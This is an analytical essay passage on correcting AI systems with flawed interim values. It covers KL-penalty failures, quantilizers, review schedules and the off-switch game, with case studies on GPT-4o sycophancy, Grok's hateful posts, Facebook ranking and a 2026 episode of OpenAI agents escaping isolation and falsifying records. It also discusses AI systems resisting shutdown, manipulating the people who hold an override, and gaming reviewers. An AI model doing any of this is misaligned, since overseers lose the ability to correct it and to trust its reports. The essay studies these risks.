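Distance penalties can fail even when they keep the measured distance very small. Because KL divergence averages the *logarithms* of probability ratios, an extremely rare outcome can become far more common without adding much to the average. Kwa and colleagues' result on heavy tails relies on this. If the reference policy's proxy scores have a heavy tail, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high expected proxy score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

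To see how, suppose the lowest possible score is 1 and the chance of a score above x is 1/x³, which makes the average 1.5. A new policy behaves like the reference policy nearly all the time, but occasionally picks an answer with an extreme score:

| How often it picks an extreme answer | Score of the extreme answers | Average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Above 1,000 | 16.5 | 0.15 |
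| 1 in 10,000 | Above 100,000 | 16.5 | 0.0024 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Above 10 million | 16.5 | 0.00003 |

The average score can rise without limit if the extreme scores grow faster than their frequency shrinks. Kwa and colleagues also show that a tiny KL divergence can't raise expected true value much when true value has a light tail, so expected true value stays near its starting level.

In the second row of the table, answers scoring above 100,000 have become 100 billion times as likely, whereas a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can't make any answer more than 100 times as likely. This matters for safety as well as usefulness, because if some of the extreme answers are disastrous actions, a small KL divergence is no evidence that they are still rare.

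Training might not find such policies. Kwa and colleagues think the proxy score and the KL divergence are more likely to both become large, which might allow true value to rise too. Their evidence that current reward models have light tails comes from testing two open models on 30,000 random sequences of text and 16,000 written by a language model. They also searched for text that one of the models would score unusually highly. Using the best text they found in 1% of outputs would have given a policy a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised its average score by less than 0.03, so the trick in the table wouldn't have worked.

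Light tails alone are not enough, however. Kwa and colleagues prove that if light-tailed errors are also independent of true value, true value rises without limit as the penalty weakens. But in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score fell. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the proxy's errors there depended on true value, and conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why current training methods work as well as they do.

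One remedy for heavy tails is to cap the proxy score. Capping works when extreme scores are mistakes, but some extreme outcomes are important. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system whose designers limit its rewards to a fixed range. The system would get the same reward for a ruinous loss as for a large one, so it would have no incentive to avoid the ruinous loss in particular.

Another remedy is a better measure of distance. Kwa and colleagues report that Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan found that penalizing differences between actions is sometimes ineffective, and proposed comparing occupancy measures instead. This makes sense because a single unusual action, such as disabling a safety switch, can change every situation that follows. But Kwa and colleagues point out that KL divergence has the same weakness when applied to occupancy measures.

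The chi-squared divergence avoids that weakness by averaging the probability ratios themselves, then subtracting 1. For the three policies in the table, it is about 100,000, 10 million and 1 billion, rising as KL divergence falls. Capping the divergence at X also limits the change in a proxy's average error to at most √X times the error's standard deviation under the reference policy. But that standard deviation is hard to estimate when it depends on errors too rare to appear in a sample.

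### The price of restraint

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that constraining a system's capabilities also limits the value it can produce, and they call for ways to reduce the risk without losing that value. Quantilizers have this limitation because the inequality that guards against disastrous actions, Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q, also applies to brilliant ones. If a human researcher has a one in a billion chance of proposing a cure for some disease, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one in 10 million chance. An even chance would require a q of at most two in a billion, and the guarantee would then allow a disastrous action to be at least 500 million times as likely as it is for the researcher.

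Restraint therefore reduces AI's usefulness most where people most want powerful AI, on problems that ordinary human behaviour rarely solves. A company that drops restraint may attract customers from one that keeps it. In the overoptimization experiments, the proxy score kept rising after true value had peaked. If customers compare products by something close to the proxy, the less restrained product will look better to them even when its true value is lower.

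Competition can encourage restraint. Once optimization has passed the point where true value peaks, optimizing less increases true value, so a company whose customers can see true value has a commercial reason to hold back. This incentive is weakest when the damage appears late or falls on people other than the customers. For example, a fund that profits from a market crash may have very satisfied investors even though the crash harms other people.

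Designers can also sacrifice less performance by limiting only the dangerous effects. MIRI describes a variant that Taylor calls targeted-impact quantilization, in which the system must have a low impact in one specified domain but not everywhere. For example, a trading system might search widely for good investments while staying close to ordinary behaviour in anything that affects market stability. This approach requires designers to know beforehand which domains matter.

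### Delegating to a stronger optimizer

A mild optimizer could also cause harm by building or becoming a stronger one. A satisficer has no reason to avoid this, since a maximizer is a very effective way to reach a threshold. MIRI considers quantilizers less vulnerable, because a quantilizer whose reference policy almost never delegates to a maximizer will rarely do so either, even when delegating would score highest.

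How much protection this provides depends on what counts as ordinary. Programmers often write software that searches for the best solution, and they increasingly hand tasks to AI agents. If a person delegates to an unrestrained optimizer in one decision out of 1,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may do so in one out of ten. The 1/q bound limits how likely the quantilizer is to delegate, but not what the new optimizer can do afterward. The bound on expected cost still holds, but only if the reference policy's average cost includes everything that human-built optimizers would go on to do.

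The stronger optimizer may also appear by accident. Demski and Garrabrant warn that any search through a space rich enough to contain agents may select something that does its own optimizing. In their example, a system creates another agent only to make money, as a step towards a larger goal. The new agent might propose plans that seem merely profitable but would destroy the world to make more money. An agent selected this way also has an incentive to appear to share the original system's goal.

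Early stopping and distance penalties limit how far training changes a system, but they don't directly limit how hard the system searches once it is in use. A language model that training has changed only slightly can still write and run a program that tests a million options. To be mild, a system has to limit how hard its tools and the other agents it uses search, as well as its own searching.

### Acting on values without maximizing them

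The researcher Alex Turner argues that a system doesn't have to maximize its values. A head of department who cares about good research might think of three promising projects and choose the one she finds most worthwhile. Her values influence which projects come to mind as well as which she chooses, but she doesn't search every possible project for the one that would impress her most. If she did, she might choose one that impressed her because it exploited flaws in her judgement.

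If AI systems can hold values in this way, a slightly wrong value needn't push them towards extreme outcomes. The head of department's mistakes might lead her to fund a mediocre project, but she would be unlikely to fill the journals with copies of one paper. This would undercut premise 3 of the argument against interim values, because capability would no longer bring strong optimization pressure.

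A system like this is hard to maintain when other people select for results. If a university promotes whichever heads of department raise the publication count most, the university is searching for extreme plans even if none of the heads is. Training selects AI systems in the same way, as when the larger traffic agents learned to stop cars on the ramp. Turner's point therefore weakens the inference that a capable system is a maximizer, but it doesn't give designers a bound like the quantilizer's.

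Aspiration-based agents have the limit built into their task. The system receives a target range instead of a quantity to increase, so exceeding the range is as much a failure as falling short of it. A department with a target of 11 to 13 papers a year would reject the plan that produces 60. The system doesn't need to know the highest achievable score. If one plan produces 10 papers and another produces 20, choosing the second 20% of the time gives an average of 12, which is within the target range.

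The target has to be worded carefully. A department could average 12 papers with an 80% chance of publishing none and a 20% chance of publishing 60. If its score depends instead on the probability of publishing between 11 and 13, it has a new quantity to maximize. Even after reaching 99%, it could raise the probability further by removing anything that might disturb the plan, such as sick leave, new research ideas or a head of department who might change the target.

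## Frequent review and the speed of the system

People could limit how long a system optimizes before they check on it, instead of limiting how hard it optimizes. Those who give this reply accept that the gap widens with optimization pressure, but they deny premise 3, that a highly capable system can open a wide gap within one correction cycle.

### A model with regular reviews

In the version of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's resource model that includes regular reviews, the person can switch the robot off, change its objective, or leave it alone at each review.

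Reviews alone guarantee nothing. Because the robot might waste resources, the safest policy in the worst case is to switch it off immediately, which gains nothing (Proposition 3). For example, a recommendation system could raise its proxy score by destroying most of a platform's content diversity for a tiny increase in ad revenue, and it could do this before the next review, however soon that came.

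To rule this out, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot is *efficient*, so it can cut diversity only to free resources for attributes in its proxy. The person can then choose a good proxy by comparing each attribute's *sensitivity*, the true value gained from a small increase per unit of resources used. If the proxy contains the most sensitive attributes, the robot moves resources to where they add more true value.

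Theorem 3 shows that, within some neighbourhood of the current state, any efficient change that raises the proxy also raises true value. The gain from moving resources grows in proportion to the size of the change. But the sensitivities shift as the robot moves resources, and the error from ignoring this can grow with the square of the change, so for larger changes it can cancel the gain. The theorem doesn't specify how large the neighbourhood is.

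Proposition 4 turns this into a condition on reviews. The person is certain to gain if

**speed × time between reviews < the distance within which Theorem 3 holds**

At each review, the person works out which attributes are now the most sensitive and puts those in the proxy. The gains add up until the attributes competing for a place in the proxy are all equally sensitive. The guarantee rests on these assumptions:

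- The person can observe every attribute and knows its sensitivity, even if the proxy leaves it out.
- The robot is efficient, and its speed has a known limit.
- Extra units of an attribute never become more valuable or cheaper as the attribute grows.
- A new objective takes effect immediately, and the robot always obeys it.

The first assumption is hard to reconcile with needing a proxy at all, as Neth also objects. The speed limit is also less reliable than it looks, because a company that runs ten copies of an agent instead of one may multiply the system's speed by ten overnight without changing the agent.

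### The same schedule at two speeds

Suppose true value is x + y, and resources limit the system to states where x² + y² = 100. The system starts at x = 2, which makes y about 9.8, and it maximizes x as a proxy for true value. Under Theorem 3, x is the proxy to choose, because at the start an extra unit of x takes much less of the resources than an extra unit of y. True value starts at 11.8, rises to 14.1 when x and y are equal, and falls to 10 when x reaches its maximum.

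People review the system once a week. One version raises x by 0.5 a day, and the other raises it by 5 a day.

| | 0.5 a day | 5 a day |
|---|---|---|
| True value peaks | Day 10.1 | Day 1.0 |
| True value is back at its starting level | Day 15.6 | Day 1.56 |
| x reaches its maximum | Day 16 | Day 1.6 |
| True value at the first review (day 7) | 13.9 | 10 |
| True value on day 14 if nobody intervenes | 13.4 | 10 |

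Both systems have the same error and the same review schedule, but at the first review people find that the slow one has made things better and the fast one has made them worse. To stop the fast system when true value peaked, they would have had to review it after about one day. After a day and a half, true value would still have been slightly above its starting level, but two hours later it would have fallen below that level.

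People can correct the fast system's objective at the first weekly review without solving the problem. With x at 10 and y at 0, they would rightly tell the system to raise y instead. The system would pass the peak again after 1.4 days and reach the opposite extreme after two days, so true value would be 10 again at the second review. People could respond correctly every week and never be better off than they were at the start.

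Weekly reviews eventually become too infrequent even for the slow system. At its first review, x is 5.5 and y is about 8.4. If the system keeps raising x, true value will rise and then fall back to its level at that review within 5.7 days, before the next review. People need to review more often as they get closer to the best outcome, because there is less room left for improvement.

### Stopping when things get worse

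Neth's simpler rule, to stop the system when things get worse, doesn't require reviewers to know any sensitivities. It can't guarantee an improvement, since true value may fall from the start, but it should limit the loss.

How well frequent review works in the example depends on timing. If people review the fast system daily, the first review finds that true value has risen from 11.8 to 14.1. They have no reason to stop it, and by the next day true value has fallen to 10. With reviews every six hours, they would notice the decline on day 1.25, when true value is still 13.9. But if they then take twelve hours to agree on what to do, the system reaches the end before they act.

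The rule also assumes that people notice a decline as soon as it starts. True value is nearly flat around its peak, so early losses are small. Suppose reviewers can detect a loss only when it reaches 1 point. The slow system has lost that much by day 14.4, which leaves reviewers 1.6 days before x reaches its maximum. With the fast system, they have about four hours.

Reviewers have even less time to correct the system when effects are delayed. If changes take a week to become visible, reviewers won't see the slow system's peak in true value until day 17, after x has reached its maximum. If nobody measures y, they may see only x, which improves at every review until it stops rising.

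People might also switch off a useful system because something else, such as a natural disaster or a hostile actor (both Neth's examples), has made things worse overall. And general prosperity might hide the damage a system is doing. Running the system in some towns and not others would help to separate its effects from those of other causes, as long as they don't spread to the other towns.

An organization may also keep optimizing a failing proxy after it has noticed the decline, and Neth mentions legal and institutional reasons for this. For example, a department that has promised its university 30 papers a year might not be free to change its target until the agreement ends.

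### Reviewers as part of the environment

A system can also affect the people who judge it. According to Neth, language models trained on human feedback show sycophancy and deception because users like the results. If reviewers' approval determines how a system will behave in future, that approval is itself a proxy for good work, and the system may come to do well in reviews without doing its work well.

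More frequent review can make errors in a system's values worse. Each review is a chance to catch an error, but if developers train the system on the verdicts, each review also gives the system information about what reviewers let through. Developers can avoid this by keeping some reviews out of training, but then they don't use everything people learn. Keeping reviews out of training doesn't help if the system writes the reports that reviewers rely on and already leaves out bad news.

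### How long agents work between checks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence on how often people check the systems they use now. It recorded how long Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software, worked before finishing, asking a question or being stopped by its user.

The median length of these runs was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It fell somewhat after mid-January, perhaps because many new users had arrived or because people had returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

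These figures are different from the *time horizons* published by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they would take a person, not how long the model runs or how long people leave it alone. METR estimated a time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take a person that long.

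The longest agent runs grew steadily, without jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic takes this as a sign that capability isn't the only cause, and that models could already work more independently than people let them. If so, the time between checks could grow quickly as people come to trust the agents more, even without any technical advance.

Short runs are reassuring only if the agent can't do much in that time. Forty-five minutes is very little for a system that drafts text for later reading, but it may be plenty for one that can delete files or move money. The figures also leave out unattended use, where reviews are probably least frequent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions up to April 2026 and excludes non-interactive use, which it describes as a substantial share of activity.

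### Human attention

The later report found that each user instruction led to an average of about ten actions, and sometimes more than 100. The agent also produced an average of 2,400 words per instruction. Someone who reads 240 words a minute would need ten minutes for that much, so reading everything would often take longer than the agent's work had taken.

Most users probably check only some of what the agent does. Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. This division is sensible, but when an objective is flawed, the harm often comes from the method the agent chooses. A reviewer would have accepted the traffic agents' goal of raising average speed, and objected only to their stopping cars on the ramp to achieve it.

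People who knew more about the task delegated more. In sessions that Anthropic's classifier rated as expert, each instruction led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for novices. Experts may need to check less because they give better instructions, but they are also best able to spot mistakes and have the most output to read.

Reviewing more often doesn't necessarily reduce the total work. Suppose that in the x and y example, each one-unit rise in x takes four hours to review. One person working eight hours a day can keep up with a system that raises x by 2 units a day, whether they review it weekly or hourly. A system that raises x by 5 units a day needs three reviewers, a faster way of reviewing or a speed limit. In practice, frequent review may protect people mainly by slowing the system down.

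Checking a random sample takes less time than checking every action, and it works well for errors that recur. If a flaw affects one action in 100, a sample of 300 actions has a 95% chance of including at least one that is affected. But if only a single action out of a million is dangerous, the sample will almost certainly miss it.

### Using AI to review AI

An AI reviewer could read everything a fast system produces and pass doubtful cases to a person. Marklund and colleagues mention two methods meant to supervise very capable systems reliably. In debate, AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. In reward modelling, a model learns to score behaviour from human feedback. Either could greatly reduce the shortage of human attention.

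AI reviewers may not tell people what they need to know. An AI reviewer judges by a standard that is itself an interim value. If it learned that standard from the same feedback as the system it checks, the two may make the same mistakes. Suppose a human reviewer catches 90% of harmful plans and an AI reviewer catches 80%. Together they catch 98% if their mistakes are independent, but only 90% if the AI misses every harmful plan the human misses.

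Optimization can also exploit a good reviewer's mistakes. If a reviewer wrongly approves 1% of harmful plans, and a system keeps submitting new harmful plans until one passes, the chance that one gets through within 100 attempts is 63%. This can happen without any intent to deceive, as long as the system keeps searching after each rejection.

In the experiments described earlier, a more capable language model judged Python solutions better, but automatic detectors of reward hacking did little better than chance on at least one task. AI review therefore looks more promising for finding specific faults, such as an altered test file, than for deciding whether people would want the overall outcome.

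### Approval before large steps

People can also schedule reviews by the amount of change instead of by date. Suppose the system must stop for approval each time x has risen by 2. Reviewers will then see true values of 13.2, 14.0 and 14.0 at x = 4, 6 and 8. If they stop it at 8, the true value will be only slightly below its peak. This works equally well for both systems, because the faster one can't go any further between approvals.

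How we measure the size of a step matters. Going from x = 6 to x = 8 lowers y by 2, but going from 8 to 10 lowers y by 6. Equal steps in the proxy can therefore come with increasingly large changes in whatever it leaves out. Limiting all changes would be safer, but people would have to measure things that nobody has thought to include in the proxy.

Approval also takes time. The fast system covers 2 units in 0.4 days. If each approval takes a day, the system averages about 1.4 units a day, less than a third of its top speed. Each day of waiting loses more progress when the system is faster.

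Many users give up some of this protection as they get used to an agent. By default, Claude Code requires approval for every action. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of them, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

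That may be a good way to supervise, but the interruption rate doesn't show how many errors people miss, because an error nobody notices leads to no interruption. People most often interrupted to give missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These are mostly problems the user can see while the agent is working.

When customers built agents on Anthropic's models, people appeared to be involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

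Asking for approval only when it matters most could slow the system much less. Anthropic classified only 0.8% of these agents' actions as irreversible, so an agent that stopped just for those would ask about eight times in every 1,000 actions. However, Claude made the classifications, and it judged each action in isolation, even though a hundred reversible actions can add up to something that is hard to undo.

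### Learning the objective along the way

Reviews are a slow way to tell a system what it has got wrong. Marklund and colleagues propose that the system could instead update its objective continually while it works. The designer could give feedback on the behavior they see, the system could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it could learn directly from its environment what the designer wants.

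Their toy case shows how much this might help. A designer who fixed the objective in advance had to provide information about every group of outcomes, at least 4 billion bits with the figures used earlier. If the designer can wait until the system has found which group is attainable, the lower bound falls to 4 bits, the most that four yes-or-no answers can convey.

The benefit depends on the system asking after it has learned what is possible but before it acts. Feedback on completed actions comes too late to prevent their effects. Questions can come in time, but only if the system represents its own uncertainty about what matters. A system that is unsure whether y matters could ask on the first day, before it has changed anything, while one that treats x as the whole of true value has no reason to ask about y.

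Claude Code asks questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it stops to ask more often than people interrupt it. This suggests it can recognise some of its own uncertainty, although Anthropic warns that it may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. We can't tell from the data how often it was confidently wrong and didn't ask.

Learning from the environment takes no human time, but the environment shows what people do now. Someone who watched the department described in the first section would see its members counting papers and might conclude that they value the count. Continual learning can make an interim value match people's current preferences more closely, but those preferences may differ from what people would endorse after adequate reflection.

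### Letting people switch the system off

Frequent reviews don't help if the system resists them. This problem can't arise in the interactive model, because the robot by definition stops when it receives the off signal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that people would need to make sure a real robot doesn't interfere with their ability to change its objective.

In 2017, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell published the *off-switch game*, a model that shows one reason why a system might accept correction. In the model, the system has a plan but doesn't know whether people would want it. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options, because the person allows the good plans and stops the bad ones.

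For example, suppose a good plan is worth 10 and a bad one −10, while switching off is worth 0. The system's expected results are:

| System's confidence that the plan is good | Acts at once | Waits, person is never wrong | Waits, person is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

With these payoffs, deferring to a person is better than acting whenever the person's error rate is lower than the probability that the plan is bad. An uncertain system therefore has good reason to defer, even to someone who makes mistakes. But a system that is 95% confident in its plan gains only 0.5 by deferring to a person who is never wrong, and it loses by deferring to one who is wrong 10% of the time.

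This is a problem for continual learning. As a system learns more about what people want, it becomes more confident and has less reason to wait for them. That is fine if the confidence is justified, but a system with a slightly wrong interim value may be confident about exactly the things it has got wrong. Delay gives it even less reason to wait. If waiting a day loses 1 point in the example, a system that is 95% confident will do better to act at once, even if the person never makes a mistake.

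Neth warns in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) that systems might not let people switch them off. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) examines the case where a system treats its goal as settled and sees no benefit in human correction. People's power to override the system is then only a risk to that goal, so the system has an incentive to reduce the risk.

According to Clark, giving the system a benevolent goal doesn't fully remove this incentive. A system that values human welfare has no reason to wipe people out, but it might gain by manipulating the few who can override it. Suppose its goal is the total welfare of 8 billion people, and 100 of them hold the override. Even if manipulation reduced those 100 people's welfare to zero, the total would fall by only about one 80-millionth. The system would gain overall if removing the risk of an override protected more welfare than that.

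The calculation assumes that welfare adds up across people and that only the 100 overseers are harmed. It also depends on the system assigning no value to correction. Clark accepts that nobody has established how common such systems are, and that a system would have a reason to preserve oversight if it expected oversight to improve its decisions.

Developers can also train a system to accept correction without relying on it to calculate that this is worthwhile. Anthropic asks for something like this in its constitution, where it tells Claude to prioritize human oversight. Neth reports some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He still thinks it is arguably easier to get systems to accept being switched off than to construct the best proxy for every situation.

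## Damage that outlasts the correction

Even a system that accepts every correction immediately has already acted on its old value. Premise 4 is that some of the resulting damage remains after the correction.

### Correcting a value and repairing its effects

Correcting a value changes what a system does next but does not undo the damage the system has already done. Repairing that damage can take much longer. The department, for example, could change its promotion rule in an afternoon, but it could not rebuild a research group in that time.

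Even if people can repair all the damage, most of the harm may come after the correction. Suppose a hospital's scheduling system wrongly cancels ten appointments a day for five days. Staff then correct the system, but they can rebook only two patients a day. The patients wait a combined 125 days before the correction and 625 days after it.

More generally, suppose a system does D units of damage a day for T days, and people then repair r units a day. If we count one unit of harm for each day that a unit of damage remains, the total harm is

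**(DT²/2) × (1 + D/r)**

The 1 in the brackets represents harm before the correction, and D/r represents harm after it. Doubling the system's speed doubles the harm before the correction but quadruples the harm after it, unless people also make repairs faster.

Catching the error in half the time cuts this total to a quarter, but only halves the number of patients permanently harmed. If one cancellation in 50 leaves a patient permanently worse off, five days of cancellations will permanently harm one patient on average.

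### Four kinds of effect

| Kind of effect | Example |
|---|---|
| Undone when the value changes | A navigation app stops sending lorries down a narrow street once its designers change how it scores routes |
| Repairable at a cost | An agent deletes a company's files, and staff spend a week restoring them from backups |
| Permanent | A system that runs a dam dries out the only pool where a species of fish lives |
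| Damage to the ability to correct | A system saves storage space by deleting the logs that would have shown what went wrong |

Whether an action does permanent damage can depend on how well people have prepared. Deleting files, for example, does permanent damage if nobody kept a backup. Developers can therefore make some effects repairable in advance, whether or not they also design the system's goals to avoid permanent effects.

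In its weakest form, premise 4 hardly needs evidence, because a mistake nearly always wastes somebody's time, and that time can't be recovered. The dispute is over how much damage lasts and how bad it is.

Damage to the ability to correct errors is the most serious kind, because it makes later errors worse. If missing logs double the time it takes to correct the next error, that error does four times as much harm under the formula above. Damage of this kind can also make other, repairable damage permanent, if nobody remains who knows about that damage, wants to repair it and is able to.

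A system can cause this damage by persuading people as well as by destroying evidence. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation, the recommender system changed its user's tastes. If a real system did the same to its reviewers, they might sincerely approve of its work. Even adequate reflection might not settle whether they were right to approve, because people may reach different conclusions if they start from their new tastes rather than their old ones. Changing people's minds is damage if they would reject their new view once they understood how they came to hold it. It isn't always damage, since the case for interim values relies on people learning.

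An error can also shift power. A company might earn so much from a flawed product that it can block any law that would make it change the product. Everyone else may then be unable to correct the error, even if they see it.

### A chatbot trained to please

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

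The error was a modest shift in what OpenAI rewarded during training. One of the changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In a shorter account published a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

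This makes GPT-4o a fairly good example of premises 1 and 2. The developers had a reasonable proxy for helpfulness, gave part of it too much weight, and then trained a model to score well on it.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday its staff could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night they changed its instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The partial remedy took about three days and the full correction about five. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, though OpenAI doesn't say how many used the flawed version.

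The correction was this quick because OpenAI still had the earlier model. Returning to an earlier interim value is easier than finding a better one, and OpenAI was still testing new fixes after the rollback. A rollback is also limited by the version it restores, which in this case may not have been free of the problem, since OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o before the update.

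Correcting the model also can't undo what users did on its advice. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article about the ChatGPT update, cites a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT wrote. Someone who actually had an eating disorder might have eaten even less after reading them. OpenAI acknowledges that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and that this had not been one of its main concerns. Its accounts don't estimate how many people acted on bad advice, so the lasting damage could be anything from slight to serious.

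### Sixteen hours on X

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, a software update changed how the chatbot Grok replied to posts on the social network X. xAI, which develops Grok, says the update accidentally added old instructions to reply like a human, reflect the tone of the post, keep replies engaging and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. According to xAI, Grok then set aside its core values to be engaging and reinforced hate speech already in a thread. Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" (NPR, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025).

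xAI's staff noticed the problem the next morning and switched off Grok's replies at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update. They then deleted the old instructions and, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports, said they had reworked the whole system to prevent further abuse.

On this account, the cause was a software fault more than a mistaken value. But xAI had deliberately changed Grok's public instructions a few days earlier. According to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, the new instructions were to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*, xAI published the line about political incorrectness on 6 July and removed it on the night of 8 July. If that line contributed, the correction took about two days instead of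 16 hours, and part of the error was a value that xAI had chosen.

Deleting the instructions changed Grok's behaviour but left its posts in place, so xAI had to remove those separately, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported. One post named an X account and accused its owner of celebrating the deaths of children in a flood. Many of the posts soon disappeared, but people had already read them, and afaqs!'s *Elon Musk's Grok AI under fire for controversial antisemitic outputs* reported that screenshots were still circulating.

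Governments also responded after xAI had switched off the replies. *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (Global Voices, 2025) reports that on 9 July a court in Ankara blocked access to some of Grok's content on the grounds that it insulted Turkey's founder, its president and religious values. Poland asked the European Commission to investigate. Whether or not the court order was itself harmful, xAI couldn't cancel it by changing a prompt.

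The old error also affected a newer model, Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes xAI's explanation that when someone asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" meme and repeated it. xAI had to add another instruction, telling the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity. The problem was easy to fix, but it shows how a system's past output can become information that later systems use.

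### Facebook's ranking formula

Companies sometimes take longer than a few days to correct a flawed objective. In January 2018, Facebook announced that it would change its News Feed, which selects the posts each user sees, to encourage "meaningful social interactions". In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (2021), Hagey and Horwitz use internal documents to describe what followed. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the aim was to strengthen bonds between users and improve their well-being. The documents show that the company was also worried that people were commenting and posting less.

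Facebook measured meaningful interaction with points. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth five, and a significant comment, message or reshare was worth 30. The News Feed then favoured posts that would earn more points. Users saw more from people close to them and found those posts more meaningful. But angry and divisive posts also attracted many comments and reshares, and publishers and political parties learned to write more of them. One party in Poland estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%.

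Facebook had early evidence of a problem in the summer of 2018, when many users said in surveys that the quality of their feeds had fallen. In April 2019 a data scientist at the company proposed limiting the spread of posts that reached people through long chains of reshares. Facebook made a related change in spring 2020, but mainly for posts about civic issues and health. That was more than two years after the original announcement, and the News Feed served nearly three billion users.

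Facebook was slow to make the correction even though reviewers had noticed the harm. When staff proposed a wider fix in April 2020, Zuckerberg was willing to test it but, according to an internal memo, would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI stood for meaningful social interactions, so he was using the flawed measure to decide whether to correct it. Facebook did not announce until August 2021 that it was expanding tests of a ranking for political content that gave less weight to comments and shares.

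A new ranking formula can change Facebook's News Feed by the next day, but it may not undo people's responses to the old one. Some European political parties told Facebook that they had changed their policy positions, not just their tone, to do better on the platform. If they kept those positions, the effect outlasted the formula. Publishers also lost readers. Topix, a site for local news and discussion, lost 53% of its traffic in the first half of 2018 and had a new owner by 2019, although other problems may have contributed to the sale.

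Facebook disputed the larger accusation that it had divided society. Its 2021 internal memo, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, argues that political polarization began to grow in the United States decades before social media and has fallen in several countries where many people use social media. This is a good argument against blaming the ranking change for polarization in general, but a less convincing reply to the narrower claim that parties changed what they posted. However, the evidence for that claim comes mostly from the parties themselves, who may have liked having an algorithm to blame for their own negativity.

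### How much damage lasted

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation escaped their isolation and obtained limited private data by breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents took part, and that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the records it evaluated.

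| Case | Time to correction | What people reversed | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 days to a partial remedy, 5 to a full rollback | The model's behaviour | Anything users did on its advice |
| Grok | 16 hours, or about 2 days from the earlier prompt change | The instructions and many of the posts | Screenshots, a court order, a meme that misled Grok 4 |
| Facebook | Over 2 years to a partial fix | The ranking of some posts | Publishers' losses, perhaps parties' new positions |
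| OpenAI agents | About 9 days from the break-in until OpenAI traced it to its agents | The agents' access | Loss of private data, unreliable records |

The cases support the weak form of premise 4, because some effects remained after every correction. They also support the part of premise 3 about reach, since in three of the four cases the effects spread widely within hours or days. But people reversed most of the behaviour they set out to reverse, and none of these errors caused a permanent loss on the scale of a civilization. Anyone defending the claim of catastrophe has to argue that future systems will be different.

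These cases also aren't a fair sample of errors in values. News coverage favours dramatic failures, so it leaves out many small mistakes that companies corrected before anyone was hurt, which makes correction look less reliable than it is. But it also leaves out mistakes that nobody has noticed, which makes correction look more reliable than it is. An error that destroys evidence or leads reviewers to accept it is especially likely to go unnoticed.

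Not all four errors were mainly errors of value. Better software testing would probably have kept the old instructions out of Grok, whatever values xAI wanted it to have. Stronger isolation could have stopped OpenAI's agents from reaching Hugging Face, even though they were willing to cheat. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded this incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Facebook's formula is the clearest error of value, because it did what the company had designed it to do. GPT-4o is the next clearest, although OpenAI might have avoided that release by listening to the expert testers who said the model felt slightly off.

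### Two readings of the record

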